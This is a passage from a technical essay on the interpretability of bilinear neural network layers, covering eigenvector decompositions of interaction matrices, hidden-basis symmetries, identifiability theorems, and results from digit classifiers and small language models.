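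The reply works if the question is what function the layer computes. It works less well if the question is how the layer computes it, because a researcher might want to know whether a model has one unit for negated sentiment or two units that cancel. As defenders of the closed form can point out, this difference has no effect on the outputs of the layer as it stands, but training and ablation both act on the units. Deleting layer A's only unit makes the output zero, while deleting one of layer B's units leaves a layer that responds to "good" even when no negation is present.

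### Eigenvectors of an interaction matrix

A matrix with 262,144 entries is still hard to read, so Pearce and colleagues break it into simpler parts. An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. Because Q is symmetric, the spectral theorem guarantees real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If the eigenvectors are e₁, e₂ and so on, each of length 1, the output becomes

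xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector contributes through the square of the input's projection onto it, with no cross terms between eigenvectors. All the interactions between inputs are therefore within individual eigenvectors, which a researcher can consider one at a time. Keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best approximation to Q with that number of terms.

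For the toy layer, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −2. The table shows what each contributes.

| Phrase | Input (x₁, x₂) | From (1, 1)/√2 | From (1, −1)/√2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "not" | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "not good" | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| "not bad" | (1, −1) | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The decomposition is exact, but a person might not choose it. Each eigenvector mixes negation with sentiment. The first responds to "good", to "not" and most of all to "not good", and readers can tell that neither word has an effect alone only by seeing that the two eigenvectors' contributions cancel. Layer A's hidden unit is easier to describe because it multiplies negation by sentiment. The eigenvectors here reproduce layer B, whichever layer the model contains.

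This happens whenever a hidden unit multiplies two different directions. A unit's symmetrised matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|). If w and v have the same length, the eigenvectors lie along w + v and w − v. When w and v are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal and opposite, as in the toy layer. Gerstner and Schütze found nearly perpendicular pairs in most of the SwiGLU neurons they measured, so this case will be common in bilinear models if they learn similar weights. Pearce and colleagues describe a negation circuit with roughly this structure in a small language model, with one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue.

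The eigenvectors also depend on how the inputs are scaled. Suppose an equivalent model stores sentiment at a third of its former size, as s = x₂/3, and adjusts its weights to compensate. The output is now 12x₁s, and the eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the new coordinates. In terms of the original inputs, they now measure x₁ + x₂/3 and x₁ − x₂/3 instead of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, even though the function is the same. Rotating the residual stream doesn't cause this problem, because rotations preserve lengths and right angles. So the eigenvectors do not depend on the hidden basis, but they do depend on treating distances in the residual stream as meaningful. A smaller problem is that if two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane can serve as the eigenvectors.

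### Starting with features, or without them

A researcher who already has meaningful features for both the input and the output doesn't need eigenvectors. She can rewrite the tensor so that each entry refers to a pair of input features and one output feature, then read off the interactions. In the toy layer, negation and sentiment are already the input coordinates, so the entries of Q are the explanation. The two diagonal entries are zero, so neither input does anything alone, and the off-diagonal entry is 2, so they act together. Reading the entries directly avoids the mixing in the table above.

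Pearce and colleagues take such features from sparse autoencoders trained on the layer's inputs and outputs. One of their dictionaries for the 512-dimensional model has 2,048 features, which make about 2.1 million pairs, including each feature paired with itself. But only 30 features are active at a time, so at most 465 pairs affect a given output on a given input. The tensor describes the layer exactly, but an analysis using these features leaves out the parts of the input that the dictionary misses.

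If only the output features are known, eigenvectors supply the input directions. The output features can come from a later layer that someone has already interpreted. One output direction describes only part of the layer. Describing all of it requires a complete set of output directions, and Pearce and colleagues show how to rebuild the original tensor from the eigenvectors for such a set. In the 512-dimensional model, that could mean 512 eigenvectors for each of 512 directions, or 262,144, compared with 2,048 hidden units. Eigenvectors for different outputs need not be orthogonal, so many may overlap. The method saves work only if few outputs matter or if a few eigenvectors dominate each one.

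When they have no features at all, Pearce and colleagues use higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey had also suggested. They flatten each output's interaction matrix into one long row and stack the rows into an ordinary matrix. A standard singular value decomposition of that matrix then gives pairs of an output direction and an interaction matrix, ordered by strength. They can break each interaction matrix into eigenvectors as before.

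Suppose the toy layer had a second output, −4x₁x₂, for positive continuations. The flattened rows would be (0, 2, 2, 0) and (0, −2, −2, 0). The decomposition would give a single pair, consisting of one interaction between negation and sentiment and one output direction that raises the first output while lowering the second. Analysing the outputs separately would describe the same interaction twice. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the strongest output direction that Pearce and colleagues found roughly separates digits with prominent vertical lines from those with horizontal ones.

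### Pairwise and all-to-all interactions

Sharkey's argument for bilinear layers is about how much input features can change one another's effects, and it does not depend on any particular decomposition. In a linear layer, each feature has the same effect whatever else is present, while in a bilinear layer features interact in pairs. If the input is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are feature directions and a₁ and a₂ are their strengths, the output contains one term for each feature paired with itself and terms for the two together. A third feature adds terms for the new pairs but leaves the old terms unchanged.

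Activation functions remove this guarantee. Let three features each be 0 or 1, and consider a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). It outputs 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. A researcher who tested the features singly and in pairs would see only zeros, and no sum of single and pairwise effects could predict the 1. In a layer with thousands of inputs, she might have to test groups of any size. For a bilinear layer, testing single features and pairs is enough. However, one bilinear layer cannot detect the three features together, so a model would need at least two layers to do so.

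Sharkey hopes this will help with superposition. If a network represents an enormous number of features, nobody can list them all, but we may still be able to understand how the network builds them from simpler ones. He borrows Chris Olah's analogy that we can understand a program by reading its code, without going through every input it might receive. With 100 input features, there are 5,050 pairs to learn for each output, including self-pairs, but about 10³⁰ combinations of features that could be present. Sharkey calls this part of his note more speculative than the rest. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) goes further, arguing that interpretability should move from searching for isolated interpretable bases to studying structures and interactions.

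This argument assumes that people can understand a large table of coefficients. Sharkey acknowledges the assumption, saying that if researchers cannot interpret large linear transformations, mechanistic interpretability would be doomed even for large linear regressions. The attention precedent gives some reason for caution. After Elhage and colleagues expanded their one-layer model into tables, they said they understood it the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table had some 2.5 billion entries, far too many for anyone to hold in mind.

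Bilinear layers make the tables larger because each entry refers to a pair. Even with the 4,096-token vocabulary of Pearce and colleagues' smallest language models, there are about 8.4 million pairs of tokens for each token the model might predict. A researcher who no longer needs the hidden units still has to find the few coefficients or eigenvectors that account for most of the layer's output, if the trained model has such a small set.

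## Whether a bilinear layer really lacks a privileged hidden basis

Both cases assume that a layer without an activation function has no privileged hidden basis. Sharkey's remark about linear transformations supports this assumption, but a bilinear layer has one nonlinear step, the element-wise product, which multiplies each coordinate of Wx by the matching coordinate of Vx. Sharkey's formula includes this step as a three-way array, with a 1 wherever all three indices match and a 0 everywhere else. Most rotations of the hidden coordinates would destroy that pattern.

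### Rotating the hidden coordinates

Take the vectors from the first worked example, Wx = (3, 2) and Vx = (2, −1). Let R be a rotation by 45 degrees, which sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The order of the operations matters:

- Multiplying first gives (6, −2), which R turns into about (5.66, 2.83).
- Rotating first gives about (0.71, 3.54) and (2.12, 0.71), whose product is (1.5, 2.5).

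So R((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) generally differs from (RWx) ⊙ (RVx), and a different output matrix P can't always compensate. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, which compute x₁² and x₂². If we rotate both projections by 45 degrees, the units compute ½(x₁ − x₂)² and ½(x₁ + x₂)² instead. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produced different hidden vectors before the rotation, but now both produce (½, ½), so they have the same output for any P.

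Changing P can undo a few rotations. The 90-degree rotation that broke the ReLU layer turns (3, 2) into (−2, 3) and (2, −1) into (1, 2). Their elementwise product is (−2, 6), which is the old hidden vector with its entries swapped, so swapping the two columns of P restores the output. The rotation flips a sign in each projection, but the flips cancel in the product.

Some changes to a bilinear layer's weights leave its output unchanged. Suppose a hidden unit computes (w·x)(v·x) and writes the result along p, its column of P. We can multiply w by s and v by t, for any nonzero s and t, if we divide p by st. We can also swap w and v, or reorder the units. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, proves the swapping symmetry and the scaling symmetry for t = 1/s. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026)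 points out that P can absorb any rescaling of a GLU's ungated projection. In a bilinear layer neither projection is gated, so P can absorb a rescaling of both.

No other change preserves each hidden unit's function, because a product of two linear expressions factors in only one way, apart from scale and order. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) makes a similar point about SwiGLU layers, whose hidden dimension has a permutation symmetry but not a full rotation symmetry.

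In an attention head's query-key space, by contrast, multiplying every query by an invertible matrix M and every key by the transpose of M⁻¹ leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, the query (3, 2) and the key (2, −1) have a score of 4. If M sends (a, b) to (a + b, b), the query becomes (5, 2), the key becomes (2, −3), and the score is 10 − 6 = 4. Rotary position encodings, which many models apply to queries and keys, restrict this freedom. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) relies on the same contrast when aligning separately trained models. It matches SwiGLU neurons by searching for the best reordering, but notes that attention's internal representations can also be rotated.

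With 128 query coordinates, M has 16,384 entries that can vary. In a bilinear layer with 2,048 hidden units, we can vary only two scales per unit without changing its output, or 4,096 numbers in total. If the hidden basis were as arbitrary as the one inside an attention head, we could vary about 4.2 million numbers.

The two cases differ because an attention head adds all its coordinate products into one score, while a bilinear layer gives each product its own output vector. Breslow describes a hidden unit as an attention score with one query coordinate and one key coordinate, both computed from the same token. With only one of each, the unit has no coordinates to rotate into each other.

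But if all the output vectors are the same, a bilinear layer also just adds up its products. In the first worked example, the sum is 6 − 2 = 4 before the 45-degree rotation and 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 after it. The general formula for a bilinear layer singles out particular axes, but some bilinear layers compute functions that don't single out any.

### Recovering the units from the function

A bilinear layer's function may not determine its hidden units. Suppose the only output is x₁² + x₂². Two units that square x₁ and x₂ produce it, but so do units that square 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, because their cross terms, 0.96x₁x₂ and −0.96x₁x₂, cancel. Any other pair of perpendicular axes also works. The same is true when the coefficients are unequal, since x₁² + 4x₂² equals x₁² + (2x₂)², and x₁ and 2x₂ can be combined in the same way. In general, when a single output needs two or more units, it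 never determines which ones.

Studying a layer one interaction matrix at a time misses the hidden units, because information about them is found only in how the matrices for different outputs relate to each other.

Now suppose the layer has a second output, x₁² − x₂², and only two units. First suppose each unit's two projections are equal, so every unit computes a square. The two outputs are not multiples of each other, so each unit must be a linear combination of them and therefore have the form αx₁² + βx₂². But (ax₁ + bx₂)² contains the cross term 2abx₁x₂, so a or b must be zero. The units must be x₁² and x₂², up to scale and order.

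This argument fails if the projections can differ. One unit can compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and the other x₁². The first unit then equals the second output, x₁² − x₂². Doubling the second unit and subtracting the first gives the first output, 2x₁² − (x₁² − x₂²) = x₁² + x₂². There are infinitely many other solutions. For example, 4x₁² − x₂² can replace either unit because it factors into (2x₁ + x₂)(2x₁ − x₂).

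The difference comes from the number of free parameters. Two quadratics in two variables have six coefficients. A squaring unit has two input weights and two output weights, but one of these four only sets a scale, so two units have six free parameters. A unit that multiplies two different projections has six weights, two of which only set scales, so two units have eight free parameters, more than the six coefficients can determine.

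More input dimensions can remove this ambiguity. Let the outputs be x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₂ − x₃x₄, again with two hidden units. Each unit must be a mixture of the outputs, as before. Any mixture that contains both products has an interaction matrix of rank 4, but a single unit's matrix has rank at most 2. So the units must be x₁x₂ and x₃x₄.

### What the theorems guarantee

In *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018) give a general condition that covers this example. The function determines the units if all their input vectors, two per unit, are linearly independent and no two units have proportional output vectors. An eigenvalue calculation can then recover the units. With 512 input dimensions, this condition allows at most 256 units. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) prove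 a result for units that compute squares, and it allows more units than inputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, it guarantees that the function determines up to 767 units for almost every choice of weights. They also note that the function cannot determine the units if there are more than 131,328, the number of independent entries in a symmetric 512-by-512 matrix.

Transformer MLPs usually have about four times as many hidden units as inputs, so covering them requires a stronger result. *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023) proves one for a large class of polynomial decompositions. The paper does not discuss bilinear layers, but a layer with at least two outputs meets its conditions on the type of decomposition. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and up to about 42,000 hidden units, the paper's bound implies that the layer's function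 determines the units, up to order, scale and swapping, for almost every choice of weights. At the usual ratio, such a layer would have about 2,048 units, far below this limit. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution.

Trained weights are not random, however, and some exceptions are easy to produce. Usevich and colleagues show that if a layer has even one more unit than it needs, infinitely many sets of units compute the same function. A layer with a dead unit or two duplicate units has this problem. This is also why x₁x₂ had two explanations earlier. One product unit is enough to compute it, so the version with two squares has one more unit than it needs.

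Stacking layers can create exceptions too. In an example from Usevich and colleagues, a network with two layers of squaring units outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². Its first layer could compute either x₁² and x₂² or (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². In the second case, the next layer squares x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, then subtracts to get the second output, because (x₁² + x₂²)² − 4x₁²x₂² = (x₁² − x₂²)². The function computed by the whole network therefore doesn't determine its hidden units, even though each layer's own function determines that layer's units. Usevich and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of weights, a deep network of squaring units has only finitely many alternatives if its layer widths satisfy certain conditions. Their networks have no attention layers or residual stream.

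A bilinear layer's function depends only on the symmetric part of its tensor, in which each matrix has been averaged with its transpose. The raw tensor also records which input weight came from W and which from V, so theorems about it can look more reassuring than they are. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) explains that a three-way tensor usually has only one rank decomposition, apart from reordering and rescaling, whereas a matrix can be factored using any basis. For a raw tensor of size 512 in each direction, the bound it quotes allows more than 87,000 units.

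The two layers with outputs x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² compute the same function but have different raw tensors. For the first output, the raw matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1]] in the layer with squaring units and [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] in the layer with units (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and x₁². Each raw tensor has only one rank decomposition, but this is a weaker result than uniqueness given the function, because the same function can have different raw tensors. The result also has little practical use, since anyone who built the raw tensor from W, V and P already knows the hidden units.

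### Which kind of privilege is lost

The architecture of a bilinear layer does single out a hidden basis, because the neighbouring weights cannot absorb most rotations of the hidden coordinates. These coordinates are therefore not arbitrary in the way that an attention head's are, and a researcher can label, ablate and follow individual units through training as she would with ReLU units. The case that bilinear layers are less interpretable cannot rest on the units being arbitrary, but its argument from signs and thresholds still applies.

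The functional claim is the one that no longer holds. It fails even if the table of coefficients determines the hidden units, because a researcher can use the table without recovering them. For some weights, a ReLU network's hidden units can also be recovered from its function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that for architectures with at least two units in every layer before the output, there is an open set of weights that the function determines, apart from trivial changes. So a bilinear layer differs from a ReLU network in that we can describe it without its units, whether or not we could recover them.

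The remaining claim, that features in trained bilinear models line up with the hidden axes, is empirical. The theorems don't support it, because they apply to almost all weights, including those of an untrained network. If W, V and P are random, the function determines the hidden units with probability one, but none of those units represents anything a person could describe. Even in a trained model, several features could share each unit through superposition, or one feature could need many units. For example, detecting "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄" by computing x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ takes two units, and neither represents the whole condition.

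There is still some reason to expect features to align with individual hidden units. One unit can compute the product of two features if w reads one and v reads the other, so a model with a limited number of units could save capacity by giving important pairs of features their own units. This incentive applies to pairs of features that interact, and it is probably weaker than the one in a ReLU layer. Sharkey notes that activation functions can remove small amounts of interference between overlapping features. A bilinear unit has no threshold with which to do this. Elhage and colleagues found that adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model made its weights directly interpretable, because they connected features to individual neurons. Training could also produce alignment without any help from the architecture, as Elhage and colleagues suspect the Adam optimiser does in the residual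 stream.

No published study seems to have measured whether features align with the hidden axes of a trained bilinear model. In their main experiments, Pearce and colleagues analyze eigenvectors and interactions between SAE features. Their negation circuit has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, but these alone can't show whether the model learned to use a single hidden unit or many units whose other effects cancel out.

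The kurtosis test that revealed special axes in the residual stream compares activations with a baseline of 3. The product of two independent, normally distributed variables has a kurtosis of 9, so even a bilinear layer with random weights would appear to have meaningful axes. A fairer test would compare the real units with those obtained by applying the same rotation to W and V before the multiplication. Researchers could then check whether the real units are easier for people or a language model to describe.

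## Whether directions computed from the weights are interpretable

When Sharkey published his note on bilinear layers on 8 May 2023, the case for them was mathematical. Two weeks later he argued in a post, *‘Fundamental’ vs ‘applied’ mechanistic interpretability research*, that safety work needs "comprehensive interpretability", the ability to identify every representation and circuit in a network or to summarise its whole computation. A commenter asked how likely bilinear layers and dictionary learning were to achieve this. Dictionary learning was one of Sharkey's main bets, but he replied, in *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*, that he was "not confident at all" about bilinear layers because there weren't yet "any empirical interpretability wins" from them.

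The main experiments since then are in the two 2024 papers by Pearce and colleagues, the later one co-authored by Sharkey. Both papers treat the eigenvectors of interaction matrices as candidate units. If people can understand these eigenvectors, it matters much less whether they can understand the hidden units.

### Strokes in images of digits

The first results come from small classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each classifier has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer, and a final linear layer with one output direction per digit. Pearce and colleagues take the direction for a digit, compute its interaction matrix, and use the embedding weights to turn each of the matrix's eigenvectors into a picture, without running the model on any images.

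Many of the eigenvectors make sense when plotted as images. For the digit 5, the two with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are harder to describe, but most count against a 5, for example by responding to an upward curve at the top right. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are large enough to matter. In a clothing classifier, the top eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

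However, an eigenvector can look sensible when plotted as an image and still be misleading. In a classifier from *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels this mistake. A person may therefore have to read several eigenvectors together to understand what any one of them does, even though they have no cross terms with one another.

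Individual predictions can also depend on the negative eigenvectors, which are less intuitive. Pearce and colleagues examined a badly drawn 5 that the model classified correctly. The positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 responded about equally. The model chose 5 because the negative eigenvectors suppressed it much less than the alternatives, so the positive eigenvectors alone could not explain the prediction.

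The pictures also depend on how the model was trained. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large weights near the edges of the image, where pixels are rarely lit. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, adding random noise to each layer's input removed these patterns and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the pictures even cleaner but returned accuracy to its original level. Two models can therefore be equally accurate but differ a lot in how readable their weights are.

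A researcher can tell that a model has overfitted by looking at its eigenvectors, without any test images. But a model trained without interpretability in mind may have messier eigenvectors. More varied training data can also make them messier. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training images by up to seven pixels, the same pattern appeared at different positions in several eigenvectors, and more eigenvectors mattered.

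### Stability, truncation and interventions

The top eigenvectors of separately trained models are similar. Pearce and colleagues matched them by rank and found cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, with generally higher similarity between larger models. Hidden units in image networks seem much less consistent, since Brown and colleagues found that they did not converge on a common set.

The comparison favours eigenvectors, though, because two models that compute almost the same function will have similar interaction matrices even if their hidden units are quite different. The digit classifiers also share the same pixels and ten labels, so it is clear which directions to compare. Still, the agreement isn't guaranteed, because eigenvectors depend on how each model's embedding scales its input.

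Agreement is weaker between models of different sizes. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the top eigenvectors of a 30-dimensional model had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6 with their best matches in a 300-dimensional model. The best match among 300 random directions in a space of 784 pixels would have a similarity of about 0.1, but that baseline is too low, since any two patterns of strokes in the middle of an image will overlap somewhat.

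The models also keep most of their accuracy when researchers discard most of the eigenvectors. The 300-dimensional classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy with only ten eigenvectors per digit. In the later paper, Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a few lowers accuracy by about 0.01%.

Ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits make 100 directions, out of 3,000 available. But the classifier has only 300 hidden units, so using eigenvectors reduces the number of things to examine by a factor of about three at best. A well-chosen subset of hidden units might also preserve the model's accuracy.

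Interventions are a better test than pictures because they show whether the model relies on a direction. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to construct masks that make the model misread an image as a chosen digit. They solved for a mask that has a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in their selected set. Adding the eigenvector itself to the image would not be specific enough, since eigenvectors for different digits overlap.

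The masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and they made the model answer "3" more often. For a classifier trained without regularisation, a mask could be built entirely from edge pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of images. This weakness was found from the weights, without a trial-and-error search for an attack.

The successful masks don't look like the digit, even though the eigenvectors behind them do. An eigenvector's picture shows what the model responds to, but not which change to an image would affect that eigenvector alone.

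### A labelling rule recovered from the weights

Nobody knows in advance the right explanation for how a model classifies ordinary digits, so one experiment uses a task with a known rule. The task comes from a challenge by Stephen Casper, in which researchers had to work out how a classifier labelled MNIST images. It labelled an image "true" if the image was similar to one particular picture of a 1, or to that picture with light and dark reversed, and "false" otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge using several methods, the original data and a hint.

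Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to Casper's network, which was not bilinear, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. They used the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs as their output direction. One large positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector showed the target image. This eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. The few eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit accidents of the training data and disappeared under stronger regularisation.

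A four-pixel version shows why one eigenvector is enough. The target is (1, 1, 0, 0), its reversal is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the direction is e = ½(1, 1, −1, −1).

- The target has a dot product of 1 with e, and its square is 1.
- The reversed target has a dot product of −1, and its square is also 1.
- An image that matches half of each, such as (1, 0, 1, 0), has a dot product of 0.

The bias then subtracts ½ from the square, giving a positive number for the first two images and a negative one for the third. The task needed a bias for this subtraction.

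This experiment is the clearest success for eigenvectors, since the method recovered a rule that the researchers could check, but the test was unusually favourable. A squared dot product measures almost exactly whether an input is "similar to a picture or to its reverse", so the rule fits into one eigenvector. A rule that required three separate strokes would not fit, because no single bilinear layer can compute a three-way conjunction exactly. The experiment shows that eigenvectors can reveal a rule close to a squared dot product, but it gives less reason to expect a readable result from a layer that has learned thousands of rules of different forms.

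### Reading word pairs from a one-layer language model

Language models are harder to interpret because their inputs are more varied and they have more outputs. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg began with a single-layer transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, and left out biases and normalisation.

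The bilinear layer in such a model receives the current token directly and earlier tokens through attention heads. For a given next token, the interaction matrix therefore assigns a weight to each combination of an earlier token and the current one, and a researcher can sort these weights. When the next token was a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one attention head combined a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon. This is a sensible rule for opening a quotation, and the researchers found it without running the model on text.

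The same table also had some strange word pairs with large weights, possibly because of noise or because the matrix has low rank. Still, sorting pairs of tokens worked well and required no eigenvectors. The researchers already had meaningful inputs, the tokens, and meaningful outputs. A closed form is most useful when both are available, which is rarer in deeper models, where the inputs to a layer are no longer simple mixtures of tokens.

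### The "swim" eigenvectors

Eigenvectors are meant to give a more general description than a list of word pairs. Pearce and colleagues examined the eigenvectors for the next word "swim" and found that they mostly responded to grammatical patterns that apply to any verb. The researchers then changed the output direction by subtracting the average direction of nine other verbs, including "run", "climb" and "eat". The new eigenvectors were much easier to describe. One positive eigenvector responded to sentences about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

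The researchers used the same weights in both attempts but asked a different question the second time, which they chose after seeing the first result. That is a reasonable way to explore a model, but it brings back some of the discretion that ready-made units would limit. They also labeled the eigenvectors by looking at the texts that activated them most, so the labels depended on data even though the directions were computed from the weights.

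The strongest positive eigenvector for "swim" was still somewhat polysemantic. It responded both to phrases such as "love to", which a verb could follow, and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin the word "swimsuit". Both responses depended on a wider context of being near a pool or other water. The two uses have the same next token, which might explain why the model combines them, but a person would probably describe them as two features.

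There is a general reason to expect such mixtures. Suppose a layer should respond to pattern a and to pattern b, which never occur together. One eigenvector can handle both, because

(a·x + b·x)² = (a·x)² + (b·x)² + 2(a·x)(b·x),

and the last term is zero whenever one of the patterns is absent. The model saves capacity by combining them and pays nothing for it. Pearce and colleagues give an example with images: if every digit occupied only one quarter of the picture, the eigenvectors would probably contain a separate pattern for each quarter. Most words and topics are absent from most sentences, so they expect the same thing in language models.

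Another problem is that the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix have to be orthogonal, but the features a model uses need not be. Suppose a layer computes (d₁·x)² + (d₂·x)², where d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The interaction matrix is [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]. Its eigenvectors lie along (2, 1) and (1, −2), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Neither eigenvector matches d₁ or d₂. The first lies halfway between them, and the second lies along their difference, d₁ − d₂.

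Truncation makes this worse. The first eigenvector contributes 1.28 of the total output of 1.36 whether the input is d₁ or d₂. A researcher who kept only that eigenvector would reproduce 94% of the output in both cases and would see no sign that two features were involved. A few eigenvectors can therefore approximate a layer well without being the right units for explaining it.

### The negation circuit

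The best-known language result comes from a deeper model, also trained on TinyStories, with six layers and about 33 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its bilinear layers and looked for output features that the layer builds in a simple way. In layer 4 they found two features active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the probability of positive words like "good" and "safe", and the other raises the probability of negative words like "bad" and "hurt". The two features have nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975).

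They then rewrote the layer's weights in terms of SAE features and examined the 15 strongest interactions behind the first of these features. Most combined a negation feature with a feature that would otherwise promote negative words. Each had little effect alone, but together they made the layer promote positive words instead of negative ones. For example, a model that was about to write "bad" would shift towards "good" after "not".

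The two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, fit this description. As in the toy negation layer, the two eigenvectors' contributions cancel when only a sentiment feature is present, and the positive one dominates when a negation feature is also present.

The combined output of these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, rising to 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the two eigenvectors explain 44% of the variation overall and 58% when the feature is active. The negation interpretation is therefore roughly right for strong activations, but much of the feature's strength depends on the rest of the matrix.

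Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit, and we can't infer what a typical feature looks like from one good example in a dictionary of 2,048. They also did not report an intervention like the image masks, such as removing the two eigenvectors and checking whether the model still completes "not" with "good". The circuit shows what the method can produce, but it would be stronger evidence if they had picked features at random and counted how many had an explanation this simple.

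### Low-rank approximations in larger models

Pearce and colleagues partly address this with a broader measurement. They also trained two models on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 335 million. In these models and the six-layer TinyStories model, they computed eigenvectors for the SAE output features of a bilinear layer about two thirds of the way through, then measured how well the largest few eigenvectors predict each feature's activation.

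A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These correlations are surprisingly high for layers with hundreds of input dimensions, and nobody selected the features by hand. So a researcher may need to read only a few eigenvectors for any one output direction.

However, the measurement includes only inputs on which the feature is active, because, as Pearce and colleagues explain, small, noisy values dominate the rest. This leaves out false alarms, where the eigenvectors predict a strong activation but the feature is off. A description of a feature has to get those cases right too. For example, a pair of eigenvectors that tracked how strongly a feature responds to French questions could score well on this test even if the pair also responded to every recipe.

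The results also don't show that anyone can describe what the eigenvectors represent. In the example with d₁ and d₂, one eigenvector reproduced nearly all of the output but blended two features. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors aren't guaranteed to have a single meaning, and that orthogonality may make them harder to interpret when many of them matter.

Low rank is also useful in a way that doesn't depend on human descriptions. If a researcher keeps only a few eigenvectors, the layer's output changes by at most the largest absolute value of the discarded eigenvalues times the squared length of the input. This bound holds for every input, including untested ones. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could support safety guarantees. It is unclear whether they would be tight enough to be useful, since hundreds of small contributions could add up.

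### How much the dictionary contributes

The output directions in the deeper language models came from SAEs, and an appendix to the paper shows how much this matters. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of one layer in their largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated the resulting features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
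|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" measures how much of the model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real output. Both standard measures of quality changed by only about 10%, while the mean correlation more than tripled, even though the bilinear layer was the same throughout. A researcher who stopped at the first SAE would have concluded that the features are not low-rank at all, and would have had little reason from the usual measures to suspect the SAE.

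A sceptical reading of this result is that the "low-rank structure of the layer" partly belongs to the dictionary. A more favourable reading is that longer training helps the SAE find the directions that the layer actually uses. The SAE is trained without access to the layer's weights, and its training objective does not reward low-rank features, so its features would be unlikely to become simpler in terms of those weights by chance.

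The favourable reading is therefore more likely, but the correlation was still rising when the experiment ended. Its final average of 0.59 was below the roughly 0.65 that one eigenvector reached in the main experiment, which used narrower dictionaries.

Different kinds of SAE can also find different features in the same activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) introduces SpaDE, an SAE that allows for concepts no single linear threshold can separate. The paper reports that SpaDE identifies concepts other SAEs miss. An eigenvector analysis that starts from one SAE's features will not cover concepts that only another SAE would find.

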